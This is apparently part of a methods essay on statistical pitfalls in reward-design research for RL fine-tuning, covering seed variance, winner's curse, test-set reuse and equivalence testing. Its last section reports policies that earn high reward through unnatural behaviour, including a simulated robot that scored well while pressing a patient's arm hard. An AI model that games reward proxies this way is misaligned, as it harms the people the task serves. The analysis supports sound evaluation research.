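Policy A answers 64 of the 100 questions correctly and policy B answers 56. McNemar's test uses only the 20 questions that exactly one policy gets right, of which A gets 14 and B gets 6. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 11.5% of the time, so A's 8-point lead could easily be luck. Bootstrapping the questions, with both policies' answers to each question kept together, gives a standard error of 4.4 points for the lead. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests would give 6.9 points.

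Sampling a model's answers at random adds more noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeats. The variation was largest on tests with 30 or 40 questions, where a single question is worth about 3 points. They recommend at least ten repeats on such tests. The repeats reuse the same trained model, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

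The GSM8K study avoided this noise by setting the temperature to zero, so the policy always output the most probable next token. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variation between questions. Averaging the scores of several sampled answers to each question is safer. In Miller's example, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance of the overall score by a third, and no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

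### Comparing policies and comparing rewards

Both McNemar's test and the bootstrap over questions treat the trained policies as fixed. A significant result means that policy A is probably better than policy B on questions like these, but it does not show that A's rewards would produce the better policy again if the researchers repeated the training. Thomas Dietterich drew this distinction in a 1998 paper on comparing learning algorithms, noting that a test that uses one trained model from each algorithm can't measure the variation that training introduces.

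In the GSM8K study, the three seeds trained with the best five rewards reached accuracies of 66.0%, 65.2% and 62.7%. The highest and lowest differ by 44 questions. Ahmadi and colleagues don't report McNemar's test for this pair, but their p-values for other pairs imply that only one of the two policies was right on roughly 140 to 220 questions. If the same holds for these two seeds, the test would give a p-value between about 0.0002 and 0.003, which is a significant difference between two runs that used the same rewards.

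The comparison between the top three rewards and the best five has the same weakness. McNemar's test gave a p-value below one in a million, but the top three had only one training run, which scored 58.5%, while the best five averaged 64.6% over three runs. A t-test compares this gap with the variation between training runs and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating that variation from three runs. It gives a p-value of 0.09, assuming both sets vary equally between seeds. The paper describes the gap as robust to the choice of seed, although training was repeated only for the best five.

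Pooling the answers from several seeds doesn't solve the problem, because answers from the same policy are all affected by the same chance variation in training. Three policies tested on 1,319 questions give 3,957 answers, but these can't be treated as independent. Miller describes a similar mistake with reading-comprehension tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one such test, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Mao and colleagues avoid this mistake in their random-reward experiments by treating the training seed as the unit of replication.

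### The variance of an average over draws, seeds and questions

Suppose one condition of an experiment uses D independent draws of rewards. The researchers train S policies on each draw, with a different seed each time, and test all of them on the same N questions. Let σ_R² be the variance between draws, σ_S² the variance between seeds under the same rewards, and σ_Q² the variance between questions. The variance of the condition's average score is approximately

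$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{DS} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N}$$

Running more seeds per reward draw reduces only the error from variation between training runs. When two conditions use the same test questions, most of the error from the choice of questions cancels in the difference between them if the same questions are hard for both.

The number of reward draws depends on the claim. Base-only training draws no rewards, so σ_R² is zero. It is also zero for the best five rewards if the claim is only that those particular rewards help. If the claim is that the search finds good rewards, each complete search counts as one draw, and the GSM8K study ran one search.

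For the random-selection control, every draw is a new set of five rewards. With a fixed number of training runs, DS is constant and only the first term can change, so the standard error is smallest with as many draws as possible and one seed each. As in an earlier example, suppose that random sets without a failed reward reach 50% accuracy and the 27.6% of sets that contain one reach 2.4%. The standard deviation between sets would then be 21 points. Nineteen sets with one seed each would estimate the average accuracy of random sets with a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 21 points for one set with nineteen seeds.

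The study's interval for its random set of five, 1.7% to 3.3%, is narrow because it accounts only for error from the choice of test questions. As an estimate of the average for random sets, the result could easily be off by 20 percentage points or more.

### The gap between base-only training and the best five

The best five averaged 64.6% over three seeds and the single base-only run reached 43.8%, a gap of 20.8 points. The three runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If base-only training varies by the same amount, the standard error of the gap is

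$$1.7 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{1}} = 2.0 \text{ points}$$

The gap is then more than ten standard errors.

The standard deviation of 1.7 points is a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.9 to 10.7 points. At 10.7 points, the standard error of the gap would be 12.4 points, and the gap would be only 1.7 standard errors.

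That reading is very pessimistic, because with so much variation three runs would land this close together only about 2.5% of the time. The t-test, which takes this into account, gives a 95% interval of 12 to 29 points for the gap and a p-value of 0.009. The gap therefore looks secure as long as base-only training varies about as much as training with the best five.

Nobody has checked whether it does. Mao and colleagues provide a warning from a similar set-up, with 500 GRPO steps and groups of four. They trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 on arithmetic problems with rewards for correct answers, using four seeds for each. These are three neighbouring checkpoints from the last phase of the model's original training:

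| Tokens into the last phase | Final accuracy of the four runs |
|---|---|
| 5 billion | 98.5%, 99.5%, 100%, 99.5% |
| 9 billion | 22.5%, 25.5%, 90.5%, 26.5% |
| 13 billion | 100%, 99.0%, 98.5%, 100% |

Two of the checkpoints gave almost the same result every time, but the one between them gave results 68 points apart. Consistent scores in one condition are therefore only weak evidence that scores in a similar condition would be consistent. If base-only training in the GSM8K study varied as much as the middle checkpoint, its single score of 43.8% would be nearly useless.

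The study's screening runs make it unlikely that the gap comes from chance variation between training runs. Most of the generated rewards seem to have had little effect, so those runs roughly repeat base-only training. Their accuracies mostly fell between 38% and 48%. If base-only runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap is still about four standard errors. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain by several points in each direction. Running base-only training under the other two seeds would test this directly and take about 1.6 hours.

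### Five rewards crossed with five seeds

Separating the effect of the reward from the effect of the seed requires several of each, which is why Wang and colleagues trained with five reward functions under the same five seeds. Besides DoorKey-8×8 and the one-legged hopper, they tested a second grid puzzle and a robot arm. These are the estimated shares of the variance in the final scores:

| Task | Reward | Seed | Remainder |
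|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher, a robot arm | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

The brackets show 95% intervals. To estimate the rewards' share, the researchers measured how much the five rewards' average scores differed and subtracted the difference expected from leftover noise alone. They set negative estimates to zero. Each combination had only one run, so the remainder includes both cases where a reward works with one seed but fails with another and any other randomness.

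In the variance formula, the seed and remainder columns together make up σ_S². On DoorKey-8×8, a single run is enough to judge a reward, because its score has a correlation of about 0.98 (the square root of 0.96) with the reward's true average. On Hopper, the correlation is only about 0.27. The intervals for these two tasks don't overlap, so the contrast is fairly convincing. The interval for KeyCorridor is too wide to be much use.

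Wang and colleagues also tried a design that takes less compute, training with one reward under ten seeds and with ten rewards under one seed. On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation was 0.3 points between seeds and 47.5 points between rewards, which agrees with the table. But on the two robots, the estimated share of total variance due to seeds was 276% and 440%, which can't be taken literally. Each estimate depends on which reward or seed the researchers held fixed. For instance, if the fixed reward succeeds almost every time, changing the seed can make little difference.

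Nobody has run a crossed design for rewards on GSM8K. Testing five rewards drawn at random from the pool would require 25 runs, five per reward. One run of each reward is already available from screening, and the other 20 would take about 16 hours on the study's hardware.

### How many seeds are enough

The t-test assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, and a handful of runs can't show whether they do. An exact sign-flip test avoids this assumption. The researcher trains both conditions under the same n seeds and calculates the difference for each seed. If the rewards made no difference, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2ⁿ combinations of signs would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Even if one condition wins under every seed, the two-sided p-value can't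 be lower than

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

The smallest two-sided p-value the paired test can give is 0.0625 with five seeds and 0.031 with six, so at least six pairs are needed to reach 0.05. Ahmadi and colleagues propose three to five seeds per configuration for future work, which is too few for this test. Six pairs of base-only and best-five runs would require eight more runs, or about 6.4 hours.

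If the runs aren't paired, the researcher can shuffle the labels of the two conditions instead. With four runs in each condition, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, and the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The existing data have three runs in one condition and one in the other, so there are only four ways to assign the labels, and p can't be lower than 0.25 without further assumptions about how scores vary.

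Ties weaken the sign-flip test. Wang and colleagues compared first attempts by Claude Opus 5 with revised rewards on KeyCorridor. The revised rewards had a success rate 15.7 points higher on average, with a bootstrap interval of 3.7 to 29.4 points. But only four of the ten pairs differed. The revised reward did better in all four, which gives p = 2/16 = 0.125, or 0.75 after correction for the six comparisons in the experiment. The bootstrap interval was very unlikely to include zero, because none of the ten differences was negative and a resample could average zero only by drawing nothing but ties, which happens 0.6% of the time. With so few pairs, the sign-flip result is safer to rely on.

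A researcher should also check beforehand whether the planned number of seeds could detect a difference worth caring about. If both conditions have standard deviation σ between seeds and the true gap is δ, an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level requires roughly

$$S \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds in each condition, and slightly more when S is small. The table shows the numbers for an ordinary t-test with the small-sample correction included:

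| Standard deviation between seeds | 2-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points, as for the best five | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 points | 100 | 17 | 6 |
| 16.2 points, as in the OLMo-2 runs with random rewards and the instruction | 1,031 | 166 | 43 |

Three seeds per condition are plenty to detect a 20-point gap if training is as stable as it seems with the best five, but they are far too few to rank the study's five largest combinations, whose single-run scores are within 2 points of each other.

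### When results fall into two groups

All of these calculations use averages, which can be misleading when training either works or fails. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint with coin-flip rewards under eight seeds. The checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy. Four runs ended between 2.5% and 17.5%, and the other four between 59% and 77.5%. The mean was 40%, but no run came within 18 points of it. A 95% interval for the mean runs from about 13% to 68%, yet no run ended between 17.5% and 59%. The share of runs that made large gains is more informative. It was four of eight, with a 95% interval of 16% to 84% for the true share.

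A few seeds can easily miss either the successful runs or the failed ones. If half of all runs succeed, three runs will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time, and their standard deviation will then understate the variation between runs. None of the three runs with the best five rewards collapsed, but this is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 71%. The upper limit falls to 37% after eight runs without a collapse and 11% after 32.

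The GSM8K screening scores also fall into groups, with six high scores and three failures well apart from the rest. Luck in training could explain the high scores. If every run had a 12% chance of discovering a better way to answer, whatever its added reward, 50 runs would produce about six high scores. Luck could account for some of the high-scoring single rewards, including the line counter, which had only one run. It is a poor explanation for the best five, because the chance of three lucky runs in a row would be 0.12³, or about one in 580. The three top-ranked rewards also have similar content, which would be a coincidence if their ranks were due only to luck.

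Different statistical tests can also give different results when a few runs gain much more than the rest. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the later one's responses, in 16 pairs of runs. The later checkpoint gained 10.7 points more on average, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 19.0, but it gained more in only 11 of the 16 pairs, which is not significant (p = 0.21). The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the later checkpoint gains more on average, but weak that it gains more in most pairs. A researcher should decide before training which of these two claims matters.

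Results can also depend on when accuracy is measured. Of 96 random-reward runs from the last phase of OLMo-2's original training, 35 reached 50% accuracy at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at 50% or higher at the end. Reporting each run's best score would have more than doubled the apparent number of successes, so researchers should decide in advance which step's score to report.

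According to the author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which source of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, and whether it shows the standard deviation or the standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. The first-attempt rewards on DoorKey-8×8 had a success rate of 58.3% with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, so a symmetric bar of one standard deviation would reach 106%.

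None of this guidance sets a minimum number of training seeds, and the right number depends on how much the runs vary. With fewer than about ten runs per condition, the simplest remedy is to report every score, so that readers can see whether the results form one group or two, which error bars don't show.

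## Choosing rewards on the test that reports the result

In the GSM8K study, Ahmadi and colleagues picked winners from 50 rewards and seven combinations using the same 1,319 test questions that they used to report the results. The highest of many noisy scores is probably too high, so the winning scores include some luck. This luck is too small to explain the gap between the winners and base-only training, but large enough to explain the order of the leading sets.

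### The best of 50 equal candidates

Suppose all the candidates are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score exceeds the true value by 1.16σ for five candidates, 1.35σ for seven and 2.25σ for 50. This is the winner's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006 as the optimizer's curse.

The table applies the formula to the GSM8K study, on the assumption that all 50 rewards were worth no more than base-only training, with its accuracy of 43.8%:

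| Source of error | Standard deviation of one score | Expected lead of the best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions only | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Questions, and seeds that vary by 1.7 points | 2.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Questions, and seeds that vary by 5 points | 5.2 points | 11.7 points |

The line counter, the best single reward, led by 21.1 points. Luck could produce such a lead only if single scores had a standard deviation of about 9.4 points, but most of the 50 candidates scored between 38% and 48%. The estimates in the table are also on the high side because all the candidates were tested on the same questions, so an easy test would raise every score without favouring any one candidate.

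Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the winner's score more trustworthy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where σ is now the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. A further term, for errors that the whole batch shares, is zero when the questions are new.

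The five large combinations in the GSM8K study scored between 64.1% and 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Variation between seeds alone would be expected to spread them by about 1.7 points. The scores therefore show no sign of real differences among the combinations, and the best estimate for the winner is the group's average of 64.9%, not its own 66.0%. The winner's two repeat runs averaged 64.0%, so leaving out the run that won the comparison reduces its lead over base-only training from 22.2 points to 20.2. The order of the four best single rewards also means little, because they scored within about 1 point of each other.

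Keeping only apparent improvements makes the bias worse. Suppose a new reward lowers accuracy by 2 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The reward will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to raise accuracy by about 1 point on average, which overstates its effect by about 3 points. A search that proposes many slightly harmful rewards can therefore record a series of gains while the policy gets worse.

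Leaderboards have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) adjusts benchmark scores for selection and finds that the leader's score needs a correction of more than 1 percentage point on seven of 14 benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, several models share the top tier. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds a consistent upward bias across 11 open-weight models when researchers tune a system and report the winning score. An ordinary confidence interval does not correct this bias, because it is centred on the inflated score. The published interval of 63.5% to 68.6% for the best five rewards has this problem.

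### How test results enter the search

The GSM8K policies were trained only on the training questions, and the examples in Kimi K2's prompts all came from the training set. But test results still influenced the search. They were used to rank the candidates and to identify the best of the seven combinations, and the next prompt included them as F1 and accuracy figures.

Putting the test scores in the prompt makes the bias harder to calculate. If all 50 rewards had been fixed in advance, the calculation could have allowed for picking the best of 50. Instead, the later rewards depended on the earlier ones' test scores. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis.

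Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much a score can be inflated when the test data is also used to make choices. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They put half the points in a training set and half in a holdout set, which is data reserved for checking results. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, took the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them into a simple classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set.

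The holdout set had been used to help choose the attributes, so it could no longer provide an independent check. Dwork and colleagues note that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap solves this problem. The GSM8K study's 10,000 bootstrap resamples can't detect it either, since every resample comes from the same questions used to choose the winner.

The GSM8K search used its test far less intensively, with about 50 scores instead of 10,000 pairs of correlations. One way to limit the possible damage is to count how much information the search received. If the earlier results fit into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ versions of what the search could have seen, and each could have led to a different policy. Combining this argument from Dwork and colleagues with a standard bound for averages gives

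$$P(\text{error} > \tau) \le 2^k \cdot 2e^{-2n\tau^2}$$

for a test of n questions. With 1,319 questions and a 5% chance of failure, the formula guarantees that the score of a policy fixed in advance is within 3.7 points of its true accuracy. For the best of 50 policies fixed in advance, the guarantee is 5.4 points.

By the last round, Kimi K2 had seen the results of 40 rewards. Each accuracy could take 1,320 values, which makes about 415 bits in total, and the guaranteed limit on the bias rises to 33 points. The formula can therefore no longer rule out a bias as large as the reported gain. The true bias is almost certainly much smaller, because an error that large would require Kimi K2 to work out from overall scores how to favour particular test questions it had never seen. But that argument depends on how the search worked.

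### Ranking on questions outside the test

The simplest remedy is to rank the rewards on a separate set of questions. A 500-step run uses at most 2,000 of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions, so the designer could set aside 2,473 for ranking and still have 5,000 for training. With 2,473 ranking questions, the error in each score from the choice of questions would be about 1.0 point instead of 1.4, so the ranking would be more precise than the study's.

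The search would proceed as before, but the prompts and the choice of the final set would use only scores on the ranking questions. The designer would then fix the set, the number of steps and the answer parser, retrain both the winner and the base-only policy with new seeds, and run the test once. The new questions and seeds remove the advantage the winner got from luck on the ranking questions and in its original training run. Training both policies with three seeds each would take about 4.8 hours on the study's hardware.

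A partial check on the existing results may need no new training. Ahmadi and colleagues saved the trained weights from every screening run. If they also kept the policies from the base-only control and the best five rewards, they could test both on questions from the training set that neither was trained on. The search never used those questions to rank anything, so the comparison would be fresh, though the original random seeds could still affect the result.

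*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a similar check. Its researchers developed a new search method by trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, then made a second version by changing the signal that ranks the rewards. The two versions came first and second in a comparison across 21 tasks. They kept those places when the researchers excluded the four robot-arm tasks, and also when the researchers excluded all seven tasks used at any stage of development. The advantage was therefore not limited to the tasks used to develop them.

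### Reusable holdouts

When data are too scarce for a separate ranking set, a designer can limit how much information each evaluation on the test reveals. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of this problem. It uses differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that no single data point has much effect on the output.

Dwork and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a model, and the software compares its training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the scores are close. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops evaluating models. The number of models it can evaluate grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as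 long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the holdout set. In another version, where 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

A related method, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's accuracy falls below a certain level, and limits the number of positive answers. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method that also gives only yes-or-no answers. Researchers are meant to use it before publication to confirm hypotheses they developed on other data.

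These methods would not suit the GSM8K search well. In their experiments, Dwork and colleagues set the threshold at 0.04, or 4 percentage points, which is wider than the range of the five large combinations. The software could detect that a reward's ranking score was far too high, but it could not reliably rank the top rewards. Thousands of training questions are unused, so a separate ranking set is easier and more informative.

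### Correcting for 21 comparisons

Comparing every pair of seven combinations takes 21 tests. If all seven were equally good and the tests were independent, a threshold of 0.05 would give at least one false positive 66% of the time. The tests in the GSM8K study are not independent, because each policy appears in six of them, but the risk is still well above 5%.

The lower threshold that Ahmadi and colleagues used, 0.05/21, comes from a Bonferroni correction. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

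Holm's method gives the same guarantee and can find more real differences. The researcher orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/21, the second with 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the GSM8K study, the top three and the 300-step pilot are each compared with the five large combinations, and all ten p-values are well below their thresholds. The next smallest p-value, for the best five against the top seven, is 0.04. This is above Holm's threshold of 0.05/11, or 0.0045, so the procedure stops there and both methods give the same conclusions.

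The best five's lead over the top seven would have been statistically significant at the usual threshold if that had been the only comparison planned. But the best five became the focus because they had the highest score, and the top seven had the lowest score of the five large combinations. The highest and lowest of five scores are usually far apart even when all five combinations are equally good.

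Wang and colleagues used Holm's correction when comparing first-attempt and revised rewards, and limited formal testing in their main results to 12 designated comparisons. They treated another large difference, 24.3% against 0.3% success on one puzzle, as descriptive, although its uncorrected p-value was below 0.0001. Naming the comparisons before training prevents researchers from shortening the list later to make the correction less strict.

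Both corrections make it harder to call a difference significant, but neither lowers an inflated score, so the best five would still have a reported accuracy of 66.0%.

### Testing for equivalence

Ahmadi and colleagues describe the five large combinations as statistically indistinguishable. They found no significant difference between them, but there may be none or the tests may have been too weak to detect it. A stricter correction would make more policies count as indistinguishable even if the differences between them stayed the same.

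An equivalence test requires positive evidence of similarity. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, then tests separately whether the difference is significantly below the upper margin and significantly above the lower one. At the 0.05 level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margins.

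The published p-values are enough to estimate these intervals for the four comparisons with the best five:

| Compared with the best five | Lead of the best five | p-value | 90% interval | Within 2 points? | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.9 | 0.39 | −0.8 to 2.6 | No | Yes |
| Top ten | 1.2 | 0.22 | −0.4 to 2.8 | No | Yes |
| Five correctness-oriented rewards | 1.6 | 0.14 | −0.2 to 3.4 | No | No |
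| Top seven | 1.9 | 0.04 | 0.4 to 3.4 | No | No |

None of the four sets is equivalent to the best five within 2 points, and only two are equivalent within 3. A designer for whom a 3-point improvement matters can't conclude from these tests that all five sets are interchangeable.

These intervals compare trained policies and leave out seed noise, so they are too narrow for a claim about the rewards. If seeds vary by 1.7 points and two sets are truly equal, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points requires about seven seeds per set, or 11 hours of training in total. A margin of 2 points requires about 14 seeds per set, or 22 hours. Without good evidence that ten rewards are better than five, the smaller set is still a reasonable choice because it is simpler to inspect.

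### Rewards fitted to one training method

A search also chooses rewards that work well with a particular algorithm, learning rate and number of steps. They may do worse when any of these changes, and testing on new questions and seeds does not correct for this selection.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward functions keep their ranking when the training settings change. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions on a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry-and-thirsty animal task. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.04 to 0.12 when the discount on later rewards changed, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. With a smaller set of 107 reward functions and four learning algorithms, they ranged from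 −0.08 to 0.25.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. Each score was an average of only ten training runs, so rewards of similar quality could easily switch ranks. But further runs confirmed large differences for the extreme cases. One reward averaged about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still significant but had shrunk by almost half, as one would expect after picking the most extreme case from many.

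Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the same task. Participants had an hour, could change the algorithm and its settings, and tried about four rewards each. The researchers examined 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final reward worked in at least the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning an earlier reward clearly beat the final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. This measure probably overstates the problem, because an earlier reward had several chances to beat the final one by luck.

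Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in some layouts. Many had rated how good each situation was without considering that the agent would add up the rewards over time. One person gave the animal a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so its best policy was to stay by the water and drink forever. The study covers only one simple grid world, but in a separate survey, 92% of 24 practitioners had used trial and error for their latest reward.

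The GSM8K search automates the same process, and its controls use the settings under which the rewards were selected. The search had 50 chances to find rewards that suit 500 steps at one learning rate, while the base rewards were not chosen for those settings. Some of the 20-point gap might therefore disappear with longer training or a different learning rate. Running both the base-only policy and the best five for 2,000 steps would test this, provided the selected set stayed the same.

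### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Even a score unaffected by luck can reward the wrong behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked for this by examining what the trained policies did. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for completion (whether the policy did the task) and most of the clips for naturalness (whether it did the task as they would expect). They did not know which search method had produced each clip.

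On two tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, walking and crawling, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the benchmark's own measure of good performance. The raters judged all nine unnatural. The robot flailed instead of walking or crawling normally. To check whether training was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned similar rewards, so the reference reward was at least partly at fault.

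The nine cases show that a high score did not guarantee normal movement. They do not show that chasing a higher score made the movement worse, because almost all the humanoid policies looked unnatural, and 70 of 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks were the lowest possible. The mismatch was less common across all the tasks, where 11 of the 75 clips that the raters considered successful (15%) were very unnatural.

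The scores also matched the completion ratings better on some tasks than on others. The correlation was 0.78 for robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, 0.36 for assisting a patient and 0.26 for the humanoid. Some failures were hard to see on video. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

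The human ratings also have limits. Both raters were study authors who knew its purpose, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Replacing the raters with a model might not help. The researchers' AI judge was about as accurate as the humans on poor policies, but its average error almost doubled on the best ones, where telling good from very good matters most.

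In the GSM8K study, accuracy matches the goal better, because whether a final answer is correct does not depend on how the policy reached it. But accuracy does not measure the quality of the reasoning, even on held-out questions. A stronger check than the padding audit would be for people outside the study to judge whether each line of working contributes to the solution, with the line-counter and base-only policies' answers mixed together and their source hidden.
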